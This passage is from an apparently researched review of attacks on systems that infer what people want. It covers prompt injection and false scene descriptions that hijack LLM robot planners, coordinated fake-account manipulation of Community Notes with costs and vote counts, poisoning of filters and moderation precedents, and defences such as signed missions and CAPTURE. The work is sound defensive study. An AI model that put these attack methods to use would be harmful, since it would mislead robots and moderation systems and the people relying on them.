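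In one response, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then took the sign's order as a reason to think moving forward was safe. This attack is close to a hijacked command, although the model seems to have treated the order partly as evidence. In the other two tasks, the drone was still looking for a safe roof and the tracker for the police car, but each accepted a sign's false description. These failures are closer to what this report calls perception errors, even though the robots read every word correctly. In all three tasks, the robot should return to normal once the sign is gone.

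### False facts instead of orders

Many robot planners know the room only through a text description from other software, which lists where objects are, what the robot can do with them and whether its last action worked. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can falsify part of this description but cannot change the user's instruction, the model or the machinery.

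The attacker first chooses an aim, such as making the robot pick up a tomato when the user asked for bread. The attack then finds the objects involved and rewrites only the entries relevant to that aim. The altered entries keep the usual format, mention only objects and actions that exist, agree with each other, and contain nothing that looks like a competing instruction.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments, counting only tasks the robot completed correctly without an attack. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the planner adopted the attacker's aim in 99.1% of cases on average, but the robot achieved it in only 45.8%. Some plans contained impossible actions, and others failed because an object was out of reach or an earlier step was missing.

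They also put ordinary injected commands in the same part of the description. On average, these changed 80.5% of DeepSeek's plans and succeeded in 34.6% of cases. The difference was much larger for GPT-5.6-luna in one simulated home, where injected commands and the other comparison attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time, while false facts changed 47.6% of plans and achieved the attacker's aim in 34.3% of cases. A model that resists injected commands may therefore still be misled by false facts.

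The planner has the user's instruction throughout, so most of these failures resemble perception errors. False rules about the order of a task, which Liu, Wang and colleagues also allow, may be the exception because they are closer to instructions.

Getting access is a large obstacle for someone who controls only the surroundings. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can already falsify the description of the scene and do not show how. In their demonstration with a humanoid robot, they wrote the description by hand. The false text made the robot leave its assigned route and walk toward a computer, but the experiment did not test whether anyone could cause this through the robot's camera.

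### When one robot's reading affects another

A sign seen by one robot can affect its teammates if a single model plans for all of them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen with teams of up to three robots, all controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The robots had to put food in the fridge, while the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

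The most useful planted text for studying teams was a false kitchen notice claiming that the mug and egg were contaminated. When a lone robot received the notice as part of its observations, it carried out 70% of the attacker's steps on average. It completed only 15% of a longer plan to put a knife in a microwave, where each step depended on the one before. Across all single-robot tests of the first task, the robot completed both its own job and the attacker's in 12.5% of runs. A monitor that checked only whether the food had reached the fridge would have missed those attacks.

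In tests with two robots, giving the notice to the first robot led the second to perform harmful actions in all five runs. Giving it to the second robot never affected the first. The model handled both robots in one request and read the first robot's observations before choosing the second robot's action. When the first robot received the notice, the second did most of the damage, so an investigator might have blamed the robot that had never seen the notice.

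Using a separate request for each robot stopped the notice from affecting the second robot. In a new set of runs, the second robot misbehaved in three out of five with shared requests and in none with separate ones. The first robot still obeyed the notice. A revised notice, which presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food, affected the second robot through the robots' shared memory in one of five runs, despite the separate requests.

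In that single success, the second robot kept to the user's stated task while it still had food to move, even when the shared planner listed harmful subtasks, and it broke the egg only after finishing. The user's clear instruction seems to have protected it until then. A robot that had to work out its task from its surroundings would lack this protection.

Nagaraja and colleagues placed the notice directly in the robots' observation data because their system could not read text from camera images. Their rates are upper bounds because a real camera would miss or misread some signs. They usually ran each condition only five times and did no physical tests.

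### Inferring a person's goal from movement

An assistive robot can save its user effort by predicting what they are reaching for. Unlike the planners above, it has no stated task, so false evidence can change the goal it works toward. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) describe a typical method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one. After each action, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as the household robot did after each letter.

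Suppose a person wants either a cup on the left or medicine on the right, and the robot considers the two equally likely. While the person moves straight ahead, the robot learns nothing about which one they want, because that path fits both goals. Suppose also that where the routes divide, someone who wants the cup turns left 90% of the time, and someone who wants the medicine turns left 10% of the time. If the robot sees the person turn left once, it becomes 90% confident that they want the cup.

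Ghose and colleagues use the term "critical decision points" for places where the routes to different goals divide, and their robot steers people toward them to learn their goals sooner. In simulation and on real robots, this method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. Steering people this way could also help an attacker, because a few observations then provide most of the evidence. The attacker could reverse the robot's conclusion by falsifying the turn a person takes where the routes divide, though falsifying an earlier movement would achieve nothing.

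An attacker might not need to falsify a movement. If a visitor puts a chair in front of the medicine, the person has to turn left to get around it. A robot that takes the chair into account will expect a left turn whichever goal the person has, so the turn won't change its estimate of the goal. But a robot that overlooks the chair will become 90% confident that the person wants the cup. This attack follows from the update rule, but Ghose and colleagues did not test it.

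*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) applies similar inference to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The system finds objects or regions that the gripper could grasp, then raises the probability of those that fit the arm's motion. Kenny and colleagues replayed recordings of 20 tasks from a real arm, including steps in making tea and fetching medicine. The operator's target was among the system's candidates every time. On average, the system reached a confident prediction in 3.7 seconds, 49.6 seconds before the first attempt to grasp.

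The early prediction would give a robot plenty of time to help, but if the prediction is wrong, the robot could spend that time helping with the wrong thing. An attacker could try to cause this error by placing a decoy beside the real target so that the same movement fits both. The recordings came from a single honest operator, so they do not show how the system would respond to a decoy.

*Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest attack. It targets models that receive the positions of one person's joints over time and predict how a second person or robot should respond. The attacker picks a false response and makes repeated small changes to the joint positions until the model's output is close to that response. A limit on the size of the changes and a penalty for jerky motion keep the altered movement looking natural.

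In one example, a slightly altered handshake made the model respond with a punch, and in another, a punch led it to offer a handshake. In a third, the attack kept a simulated ticket inspector from approaching a passenger. The models used recorded movements from pairs of people, and the attacker changed the recorded numbers. Koren and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that someone would make such a movement by accident. These examples do not show whether an attacker could perform one accurately enough to fool a robot's camera.

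The attack also doesn't show whether the model inferred a false intention, because the model converts one sequence of movements directly into another and may not represent the person's goal. If a robot passed the same distorted movements to a system like Ghose and colleagues', the perception error would lead that system to infer the wrong goal. None of these three studies shows an attacker doing this to a physical robot.

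### Limiting what a robot may do

Most defences act just before a robot moves. Of the 61 defences that Liu, Guo and colleagues surveyed, 46 cover the commands that turn a plan into action, while only 5 cover signs and other readable parts of the surroundings. Typical measures limit a robot's speed, force or reach, or use a separate monitor to stop dangerous actions. These can work whatever caused the bad plan. However, a monitor may react too late or repeatedly stop safe, useful work.

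Safety limits also don't catch harmless actions that the user never wanted. For example, the hospital robot can take medicine to Station 103 without hitting anyone. Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking, and their AuthGuard-R system adds a second check to prevent it.

Before the robot starts, the operator approves and cryptographically signs a structured mission. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any numerical limits and an expiry time. The language model can propose actions but cannot alter the mission. The system also labels each piece of information by its source. For example, the robot can learn from text in its camera feed that a door is closed, but that text cannot change its destination.

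Every proposed action then has to pass two gates. The first checks that the signed mission allows it, and the second checks that it is physically safe. In a test with 11 actions that were safe but unauthorised, the safety gate alone let all of them through, while the two gates together stopped them all.

Chepuri and Srivastava then tried 240 attacks on two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions. This result does not depend on the model recognising an attack, but it does depend on how the mission is written. In an early run, AuthGuard-R let the robot return to base because the mission did not include the condition that its battery must be low. It rejected the same action once the mission included that condition.

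The gates also rely on a trusted description of the robot's surroundings. If an attacker falsified that description, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did, an unauthorised object might pass as the approved one. Chepuri and Srivastava exclude such attacks from their guarantees and have not yet tested the system in a full simulator or on a robot.

How much AuthGuard-R would hinder useful work is uncertain. It accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but a gate that wrongly rejected a third of such actions would still accept seven in a row about 6% of the time. AuthGuard-R also stops whenever information is missing or a check fails. If Station 101 really has closed, the robot must wait for a newly signed mission, and an attacker could use false notices to cause repeated delays.

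Signed missions suit hospitals and warehouses better than streets. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication assumes a known group of trusted people, whereas a self-driving car may need to follow a sign held by an unfamiliar road worker. They argue that robots must judge whether an instruction fits the situation, which is much harder than verifying a signature.

Neither gate would necessarily stop the visitor with the letters. Suppose the owner signs a mission to clear the hall table and allows the robot to store or recycle letters. After finding three planted letters, the robot chooses recycling, which is both safe and authorised. AuthGuard-R prompts the operator to clarify important details before signing, so a more careful mission would specify what to do with letters, and the planted ones would no longer affect the robot's choice. But the owner would then have to specify in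 advance every preference that the robot might otherwise have learned by watching.

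## What can coordinated users do to a moderation system?

No single user can say what an online community considers acceptable, so platforms often estimate it from what people report, rate and appeal against. A coordinated group can supply some of that evidence. The best-studied case is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. In simulations that left out several of X's safeguards, a single account could hide some published notes, and fewer than ten votes could get some weaker notes published. There is much less evidence about false reports, and less still about language-model moderators that learn from users.

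### Evading a rule or changing it

Users can influence a moderation system in several ways, depending on what it learns from.

| What users can do | How this could mislead the system about the community's standards |
|---|---|
| Post content | Makes unusual material look normal |
| Report other people's posts | Makes acceptable posts look like violations |
| Rate posts or decisions | Fakes approval or disapproval |
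| Appeal against removals | Makes correct removals look like mistakes |
| Supply examples for a classifier | Changes which words or images it associates with violations |

Coordinated users can train a toxicity filter to treat a harmless word as an insult, so that it blocks other people's messages too. The filter reads those messages correctly but applies the wrong standard, which makes this closer to a misinferred goal than a perception error. Misspelling an insult to get it past the filter causes a perception error on that one message and leaves the filter's rule unchanged.

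*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops about a phone keyboard that would warn people before they sent a toxic message. The 18 participants included content moderators and people who regretted messages they had sent. The workshops identified a risk that users might manipulate the underlying model to cause more harm, but nobody tried this.

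Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of attack on email much earlier. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. Users correctly mark them as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In a targeted version, the attacker uses words likely to appear in a particular email, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter blocks it.

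A small calculation shows why 1% can be enough. Suppose the filter has seen 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 wanted ones, and "meeting" appears in 5 of the spam emails and 50 of the wanted ones. If the filter scores a word by dividing its frequency in spam by the sum of its frequencies in both groups, "meeting" scores 9%. After the attacker adds 100 spam emails containing the word, it scores 67%. The attacker supplied 1% of all the emails but 65% of those containing "meeting". Every label was correct, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack.

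### How Community Notes estimates agreement

Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

The central part of the system predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe it, the model is

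r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall average.
- i_u, the rater's intercept, measures how generous the rater is.
- i_n, the note's intercept, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

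The system estimates all these numbers together from the record of who rated what. The viewpoints have no preset meaning, though in practice they usually correspond to political orientation. A note generally needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must also pass other checks.

If the raters' numbers are fixed, estimating a note's numbers means fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The slope is f_n, and the height of the line at viewpoint zero is i_n. Support from both sides raises the line instead of tilting it, as support from one side would.

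Suppose all raters have a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and ignore generosity, the overall average and the penalties that keep the estimates small. If the +1 group gives a note an average rating of 1 and the −1 group gives it 0, the note's intercept, which is its predicted rating at a viewpoint of 0, is 0.5. If attackers posing as members of the −1 group raise that group's average to 0.5, the intercept rises to 0.75.

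| Ratings | Simple average | Note's intercept | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 from +1 say helpful, 10 from −1 say not helpful | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 10 fake supporters at +1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 10 fake supporters at −1 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Fake supporters on the side that already likes the note have no effect, which is the strength of this design. But ten fake accounts on the other side, the −1 group, have a large effect because they supply half of that group's ratings, even though they supply only 9% of all ratings.

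These intercepts can't be compared with X's threshold of 0.40, because the full model subtracts the average and the rater's generosity and pulls scores toward zero. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the pull is equivalent to starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. After the other terms are subtracted, a note with nine ratings needs an average of about 0.80 to reach the threshold, while one with 90 ratings needs only 0.44. The pull makes it harder for a few accounts to publish a note nobody else has rated, but also delays good notes.

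Selvam and colleagues found that a negative vote can raise a note's score. Suppose nearly all of a note's raters have viewpoints around −0.5 and like it. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line becomes steeper, which may raise its height at zero and therefore the note's score.

### Faking agreement between opponents

To pose as both sides, attackers first need accounts that the system places on each side. Selvam and colleagues show how a group could carry out this attack in two phases. First, each account votes on existing notes as a real person with its chosen viewpoint would. Then all the accounts rate the target note as helpful, and the system treats their votes as agreement between people who normally disagree.

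To choose convincing votes, the attacker has to estimate how the system will score recent notes. X publishes its code and ratings, but the ratings appear 48 hours late. Selvam and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict a note's intercept and viewpoint from its text. They simulated 100 accounts that each voted on 100 notes. The accounts reached viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, close to the intended range of −0.5 to 0.5.

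For the second phase, they estimated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to pass the publication threshold. Fewer than ten ratings from viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached would be enough for 7.0% of notes with below-median scores. If attackers could occupy any viewpoint from −1 to 1, this rose to 10.7%, the figure the paper emphasises. The attack could lift at most 1.0% of notes with scores in the bottom quarter, and none that scored low enough to count as "not helpful".

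A low score does not always mean that a note is bad. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed X's other main checks, and about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Some of the notes that an attacker could get published might therefore deserve publication. The 7.0% is best read as a measure of how easily the score moves.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs about $30.50, based on ten accounts at $3 a month and ten votes at 5 cents each. The only votes included are those on the target note, and 100 preparatory votes from each account would add $50 at the same price. The attack would still be cheap, and the attacker could reuse the accounts, though each use would give X more evidence that the accounts vote together.

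### Hiding helpful notes

Coordinated users may find it easier to hide a published note than to publish a weak one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The researchers had set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. Even without attackers, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes in their baseline test.

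They then made some raters vote against helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint scale and rate everything else honestly. When these coordinated raters made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note they targeted. Notes on the other side were hardly affected. Attackers needed between 5% and 19% of the raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and whether they preferred to rate their own side's notes.

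X's algorithm includes a filter that discards raters whose votes match the algorithm's decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In a related test, where attackers voted against helpful notes from both sides, the filter worked well until the attackers made up about 12% of raters. Beyond that, they influenced the decisions enough to make their own votes appear accurate, so the filter stopped removing them. Any check that compares raters with the consensus has this weakness if attackers can change the consensus.

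Twenty percent of X's raters would be roughly 230,000 accounts, based on the 1.15 million or so listed in its June 2025 data, but attacking a single note could take far fewer. Truong and colleagues scattered their attackers at random across the simulated notes, whereas real attackers could all rate the same one. The simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, so a 20% share comes to about 18 hostile votes per note.

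Laprevotte's simulations suggest that a similar number of chosen votes would often be enough on real notes. The simulations add votes from coordinated accounts to 10,000 pending and 10,000 published notes, using a reconstruction of X's core scoring model.

| Coordinated accounts, at most | Pending notes published, new accounts | Pending notes published, established accounts | Published notes hidden, new accounts | Published notes hidden, established accounts |
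|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 32.1% | 18.3% | 69.1% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 69.5% | 66.5% | 84.9% | 92.6% |

Hiding notes is easier partly because most published notes score barely above the threshold (the median intercept in Laprevotte's reconstruction was 0.416), so one hostile vote can be enough to hide one. In groups of ten, new accounts did better than established ones at publishing notes, but Laprevotte assumed, as a worst case, that attackers could choose which side each new account appeared to be on.

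People have already tried to hide notes in this way. *Get Noted* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* investigation, describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, the channel asked subscribers to rate a note on one of its own X posts as unhelpful. The note had been visible, but lost its "helpful" status about 24 hours later. The investigation found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

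The timing does not prove that the appeal worked. Publishing a note attracts more ratings, and the note may lose its status because ordinary contributors dislike it. But Laprevotte's figures suggest that only a handful of the subscribers would have needed to be active contributors for the appeal to work.

### Which safeguards did the studies leave out?

X does not rely on the core model alone. Selvam and colleagues list several safeguards that their attack simulations left out:

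- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar voting patterns, and can discard their ratings or recalculate scores without them.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.
- It holds some notes back to collect more ratings before displaying them.

Requiring ratings from both sides would hardly slow the two-phase attack, since the attackers already have accounts on both sides. Detecting similar voting patterns is more promising, especially against a group that reuses its accounts. Selvam and colleagues also assumed that nobody would vote after the attackers, but honest contributors who see a bad note may vote it down again.

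Laprevotte's reconstruction kept the requirement for a minimum number of helpful ratings but left out filters based on the reasons raters give, filters for careless rating, and votes from randomly sampled contributors. It passed only 59.7% of the notes that the real core model had published. Truong and colleagues included the filter for inaccurate raters, but their results do not show how well X's checks for coordinated voting would have worked.

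X has also changed its scoring. According to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), a May 2025 update extended its detection of coordination to links between note writers and raters. In November 2025, X added another scoring model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model's initial evaluation. Good notes should appear sooner as a result, but an attacker might also need fewer fake votes. None of the three attack studies tested that model.

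The most direct response to the two-phase attack came from Selvam and colleagues themselves, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI. X now calculates a separate score from ratings it has requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X does not publish the note. Attackers can still rate any note, but they cannot choose when X asks them for a rating.

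If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every vote in the sample. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this would make the attack about 100 times as expensive, based on their cost model rather than a test of the deployed system. The safeguard also needs enough sampled ratings to be informative. Laprevotte compared two groups of unpublished notes, and only 5.5% of one group and 28.8% of the other had at least three ratings from randomly sampled contributors.

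Another proposal gives more weight to raters with a good record. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, multiply the note's intercept by a number ρ for each rater:

r̂ = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

A rater whose votes closely follow the estimated quality of notes, after allowing for viewpoint, gets a high ρ and more influence. X's model in effect sets ρ to 1 for everyone. It also treats new raters as neutral until they have voted enough to show otherwise. This keeps the estimates stable, but it means a newcomer's support can look impartial.

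Goyal and colleagues tested their method against 100 simulated groups of hostile raters who voted against good notes from the other side. The method reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8.2% for groups of 10 and 38.8% for groups of 40. The gain is modest, perhaps because the simulated attackers were real accounts with established records. Goyal and colleagues warn that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it, and a patient attacker could vote honestly for months before attacking.

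### Has the system learned the wrong standard?

A successful attack on a note gives the system a false estimate of what a group of people think. This is a narrow form of misinferred preference. X's software is still designed to publish notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful, and it may evaluate the next note correctly.

The accounts' false viewpoints outlast any single attack, because the system will keep treating them as evidence of agreement. X recalculates the model every hour, so it could undo this by identifying the accounts and removing their votes. But X locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, so attackers may only have to control the status until then.

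Changing the standard for all notes would probably take far more accounts than attacking one note. The system learns its viewpoint scale from patterns of disagreement, so a large enough group might change what the scale measures. For example, if enough accounts always disagreed about the style of notes, the system might treat agreement between people with different tastes in style as agreement across political lines. No study has tested this.

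### False reports

User reports often determine which posts a platform reviews. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, note that people may also report posts to express political disagreement, to pursue a vendetta or as part of a coordinated effort to get a post removed. They asked 2,936 people in the United States to try different reporting forms, and some participants wanted platforms to protect users from false reports. The experiment measured how fair the forms seemed, so it doesn't show how often false reports succeed or how serious the problem is.

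The harm depends on what the platform does with reports. If it only sends reported posts to a reviewer who applies a fixed rule, false reports mainly waste time. If it automatically hides a post after enough reports, attackers can silence someone without changing any standard. If it trains a classifier on the reports, attackers may be able to change the standard, because each report serves as a label. Their influence then resembles that of the raters who corrupted a chatbot's reward model with false preferences.

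False reports can mislead a classifier even if honest people review every one. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 2% of the acceptable posts they check. If a group falsely reports 5,000 posts in a particular dialect, the reviewers will remove about 100 of those posts. A classifier that treats removed posts as examples of violations may learn to associate the dialect with rule-breaking. Also training it on the 4,900 posts that the reviewers kept would largely correct this, so a platform should record the reports it rejects as well as those it upholds.

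Appeals create the opposite risk. If reviewers sometimes restore posts that broke the rules, a group that appeals every removal will get more mistaken reversals than people who appeal only when they have a good case. A classifier that learned only from successful appeals would gradually become too lenient toward the group's posts.

### Moderators that learn from past decisions

A language model could learn a community's standards by training on reports and appeals, or by reading past decisions before it judges a new post. Most published attack experiments have targeted rating systems like X's instead. X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, but people still rate those notes. Truong and colleagues suggest that giving language models a larger role could make coordinated manipulation easier, though they did not test this.

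The closest existing proposal, Laprevotte's rule, uses precedents but no language model. Under this rule, X would also publish a note if the ratings supporting it were at least as strong as those behind five already published notes. The comparison covers support and opposition from each side, the number of raters on each side, and how many of them hold strong views. The new note must also have minimum support, must not have weaker evidence than any rejected note, and must still qualify after one more strongly negative vote.

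Adding this rule to the core model made notes harder to hide but easier to publish. In simulations, one established account could hide 5.6% of published notes, down from 24.4%, while five could publish 17.7% of pending notes, up from 4.0%. Requiring a note to qualify even without one of its supporting votes lowered the share they could publish to 11.9%, but the rule then published fewer additional notes.

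Laprevotte proves that adding a precedent can only make it easier for later notes to qualify. An attacker might therefore fake agreement on five notes with unusually weak support and use them to lower the standard for many others. The standard would stay lower for as long as those notes remained precedents. Laprevotte's simulations kept the set of precedents fixed, so they did not include this attack.

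A language-model moderator that looked up similar cases could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it has a record of 100,000 decisions and reads the five most similar ones before judging a post. An attacker who obtains three misleading decisions about a rare slang term controls 0.003% of the record but 60% of what the model reads when the term next appears. If the system then adds the model's decision to the record, the mistake can become a precedent too, much as an assistant's memory can fill with entries that support a planted one.

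An attacker might obtain such decisions by posting borderline material where nobody is likely to report it, or by appealing repeatedly until a reviewer makes a mistake. It is an open question whether a model would follow these precedents when they conflicted with a written rule. A clear rule would probably help, as the user's explicit instruction helped the robot that received a false kitchen notice. Communities are most likely to rely on precedents where their written rules are vague, so a few misleading cases would have the most influence there.

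## How well can defences separate real evidence of preferences from planted evidence?

Planted letters, false memory notes and faked moderation precedents work because they look like real evidence of what people want. A system that accepts every apparent change in preferences is easy to steer, but one that rejects them all gradually stops serving its user, because people do change their minds. A recent theorem quantifies this tradeoff for simple defences. Defences that use more information do better, but they can lose much of their advantage when the attacker knows how they work.

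### Why simple rules must make mistakes

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has recorded that its user likes detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads a sentence saying that the user now prefers brief summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, or may want brevity only for certain meetings. The sentence could also be a sarcastic reply to a long answer, or an attacker may have put it in a document that the assistant retrieved.

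A simple defence might check only how long ago the old preference was last confirmed (recency) and which channel the new claim came through (provenance). An attacker can wait until the old preference is out of date, and can sometimes get the user to paste planted text into the conversation so that it comes through the user's own channel. A genuine change can also look like an attack if the assistant learns of it from a summarised document.

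Let F be the share of planted claims that a rule accepts, and M the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Hossain and colleagues prove that, for any rule that reads only recency and provenance, the attacker's best imitation leads to

F + M ≥ 1 − δ

δ measures how well anyone could use those two facts to tell the two kinds of claim apart. It is the largest gap any rule can achieve between the share of genuine changes it accepts and the share of planted claims it accepts. δ is 0 if the imitation is perfect and 1 if some rule can separate the claims without error.

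Suppose δ is 0.2. A rule that accepts 90% of genuine changes must also accept at least 70% of planted claims. To reject every planted claim, a rule would have to reject at least 80% of genuine changes. If planted and genuine claims are equally common, any rule has an average error rate of at least (1 − 0.2)/2, or 0.4.

The system can avoid this limit by asking the user, because the answer is new information. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1, asking a question has a loss of 0.1, and the answer is wrong 5% of the time. Asking every time then gives an average loss of 0.15, well below 0.4. The system does better still if it asks only when its best guess has more than a 15% chance of being wrong.

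The case for asking is weaker when attacks are rare. If only one contradiction in a hundred is planted, a system that accepts them all is wrong 1% of the time, and a question that carries a penalty of 0.1 is not worth asking. But this calculation counts accepting a planted preference and missing a real change as equally bad. A question may still be worthwhile if accepting a planted preference could do far more harm, for example by leading the agent to send private information to a stranger.

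### What the theorem assumes

The attacker in the theorem knows the defence, including its trained weights, and can see the conversation with its timestamps and source labels. They choose when to act, which compromised document or tool to use, and how to word the claim. But they cannot impersonate the user or corrupt the answer to a clarifying question.

Much of the apparent value of asking questions comes from assuming that the answers are honest. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is partly circular, because their definition of a genuine change depends partly on what the user confirms. The theorem shows that an accurate, low-burden question helps, but it doesn't show that questions are accurate in practice.

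The limit also applies only to rules that use nothing beyond recency and provenance. A system that reads the whole history could notice, for example, that the user has switched between the same two preferences before. Hossain and colleagues prove that extra history cannot increase the lowest achievable error against a fixed attacker, and often reduces it. An attacker who can also imitate the history might remove that benefit.

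To see how much history helps in practice, the researchers matched 480 attacks with 480 genuine changes on similar topics and at similar points in a conversation. For these pairs, they estimated δ at about 0.34 for their simulated attacker, which puts the limit at 0.66. A provenance filter, which accepts updates only from the user's channel, accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones. These error rates add up to 0.66, which is about the estimated limit. A separate classifier that read the full histories averaged 83.5% accuracy across the two kinds of claim, so its error rates add up to only 0.33.

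### How CAPTURE decides

Hossain and colleagues' own system, CAPTURE, uses the history. A small language model first extracts any claim about the user's preferences, along with how widely it applies and how long it is likely to last. A trained component called the gate then chooses one of six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. It asks when it is too unsure which action is right, at most about once in twelve turns.

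CAPTURE keeps quarantined claims in memory but does not let them affect answers. If nothing supports a claim within about two weeks, CAPTURE discards it. This process accounted for 58% of the attacks it blocked. CAPTURE also stores lasting preferences separately from those that apply to one project or session. Replacing a lasting preference takes at least two confident statements through the user's channel in different sessions, or three in the same session, so one planted sentence should not be enough.

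The test of CAPTURE used 480 simulated conversations with 96 simulated users. The conversations included stable preferences, genuine changes, jokes and typing errors, planted preferences, and requests that conflicted with safety rules. In the table, "followed" means the preference affected a later answer. The Transformer is a standard neural network that learned from the same labelled examples but lacks CAPTURE's layered memory.

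| System | Planted preferences followed | Planted preferences followed, outside testers' attacks | Planted preferences followed, adaptive attack | Genuine changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that favours recent information | 51.6% | 50.4% | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Provenance filter | 20.0% | 26.3% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| Transformer | 15.9% | 22.5% | 27.9% | 82.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 18.3% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

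The provenance filter's two error rates add up to about 46% in this test. This total can fall below the 66% limit because the limit applies only when both errors are measured on comparable claims, and this test measured them on different kinds.

CAPTURE beat the provenance filter on both measures under the ordinary attack. Much of the improvement came from training on labelled examples, since the Transformer did nearly as well. Without provenance, though, CAPTURE's rate of following planted preferences was 14 percentage points higher.

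The filter's main weakness was text that users pasted into the conversation themselves. It followed 43.6% of planted preferences that arrived this way, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. The filter did slightly better than CAPTURE on instructions hidden in retrieved documents, following 4.8% compared with 7.0%. A filter of this kind would probably have stopped the Role Grounding Attack, since the attacker's post didn't come through the user's channel.

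### When the attacker knows the defence

The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's trained weights. For each planted claim, the attacker generated 32 paraphrases and chose the one most likely to be accepted and least likely to lead to quarantine or a question. This raised the attack's success rate against CAPTURE from 11.5% to 24.7%. The same attack succeeded 22.1% of the time against the provenance filter, but the difference between the two defences was too small to be statistically reliable.

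This does not show that the filter is as secure as CAPTURE, because the attacker changed only the wording of each claim, which hardly matters to a filter that relies on the channel. Someone adapting to the filter would try to get text into the user's own messages, where ordinary attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time. Under the adaptive attack, pasted text succeeded against CAPTURE 38.1% of the time. Both defences are therefore weak when users unknowingly pass on an attacker's words.

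Patient attackers are also a problem. About a fifth of the ordinary attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE repeated a small change over many turns, which looks much like a gradual change of mind. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

The questions helped modestly. Without them, the rate at which CAPTURE followed planted preferences rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the rate at which it followed genuine changes fell by 3.6 points. With the same allowance of questions, a simpler memory system reduced its rate of following planted preferences by only 4.3 points, from 34.8% to 30.5%. It asked at worse moments, so an assistant also needs to identify when a question would help.

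Hossain and colleagues estimated that delaying an answer by a turn reduced its usefulness by about 0.094 on their scale, and the simulated answers were wrong 8% of the time. These figures resemble those in the worked example, but their scale differs from the theorem's, so they do not prove that asking was worthwhile.

The simulated conversations may also overstate the performance of a system trained on similar ones. In another test, 40 people used a neutral assistant over two to three weeks, and Hossain and colleagues later inserted 240 attacks into copies of their conversations. CAPTURE followed 12% of the planted preferences and the provenance filter 15%, a much smaller gap than in the simulated conversations. Any questions CAPTURE asked were answered from the participants' earlier labels, so the test did not cover misunderstood questions. CAPTURE also took about 2.5 seconds per turn, compared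 with 0.5 seconds for the filter.

### Other ways to limit planted evidence

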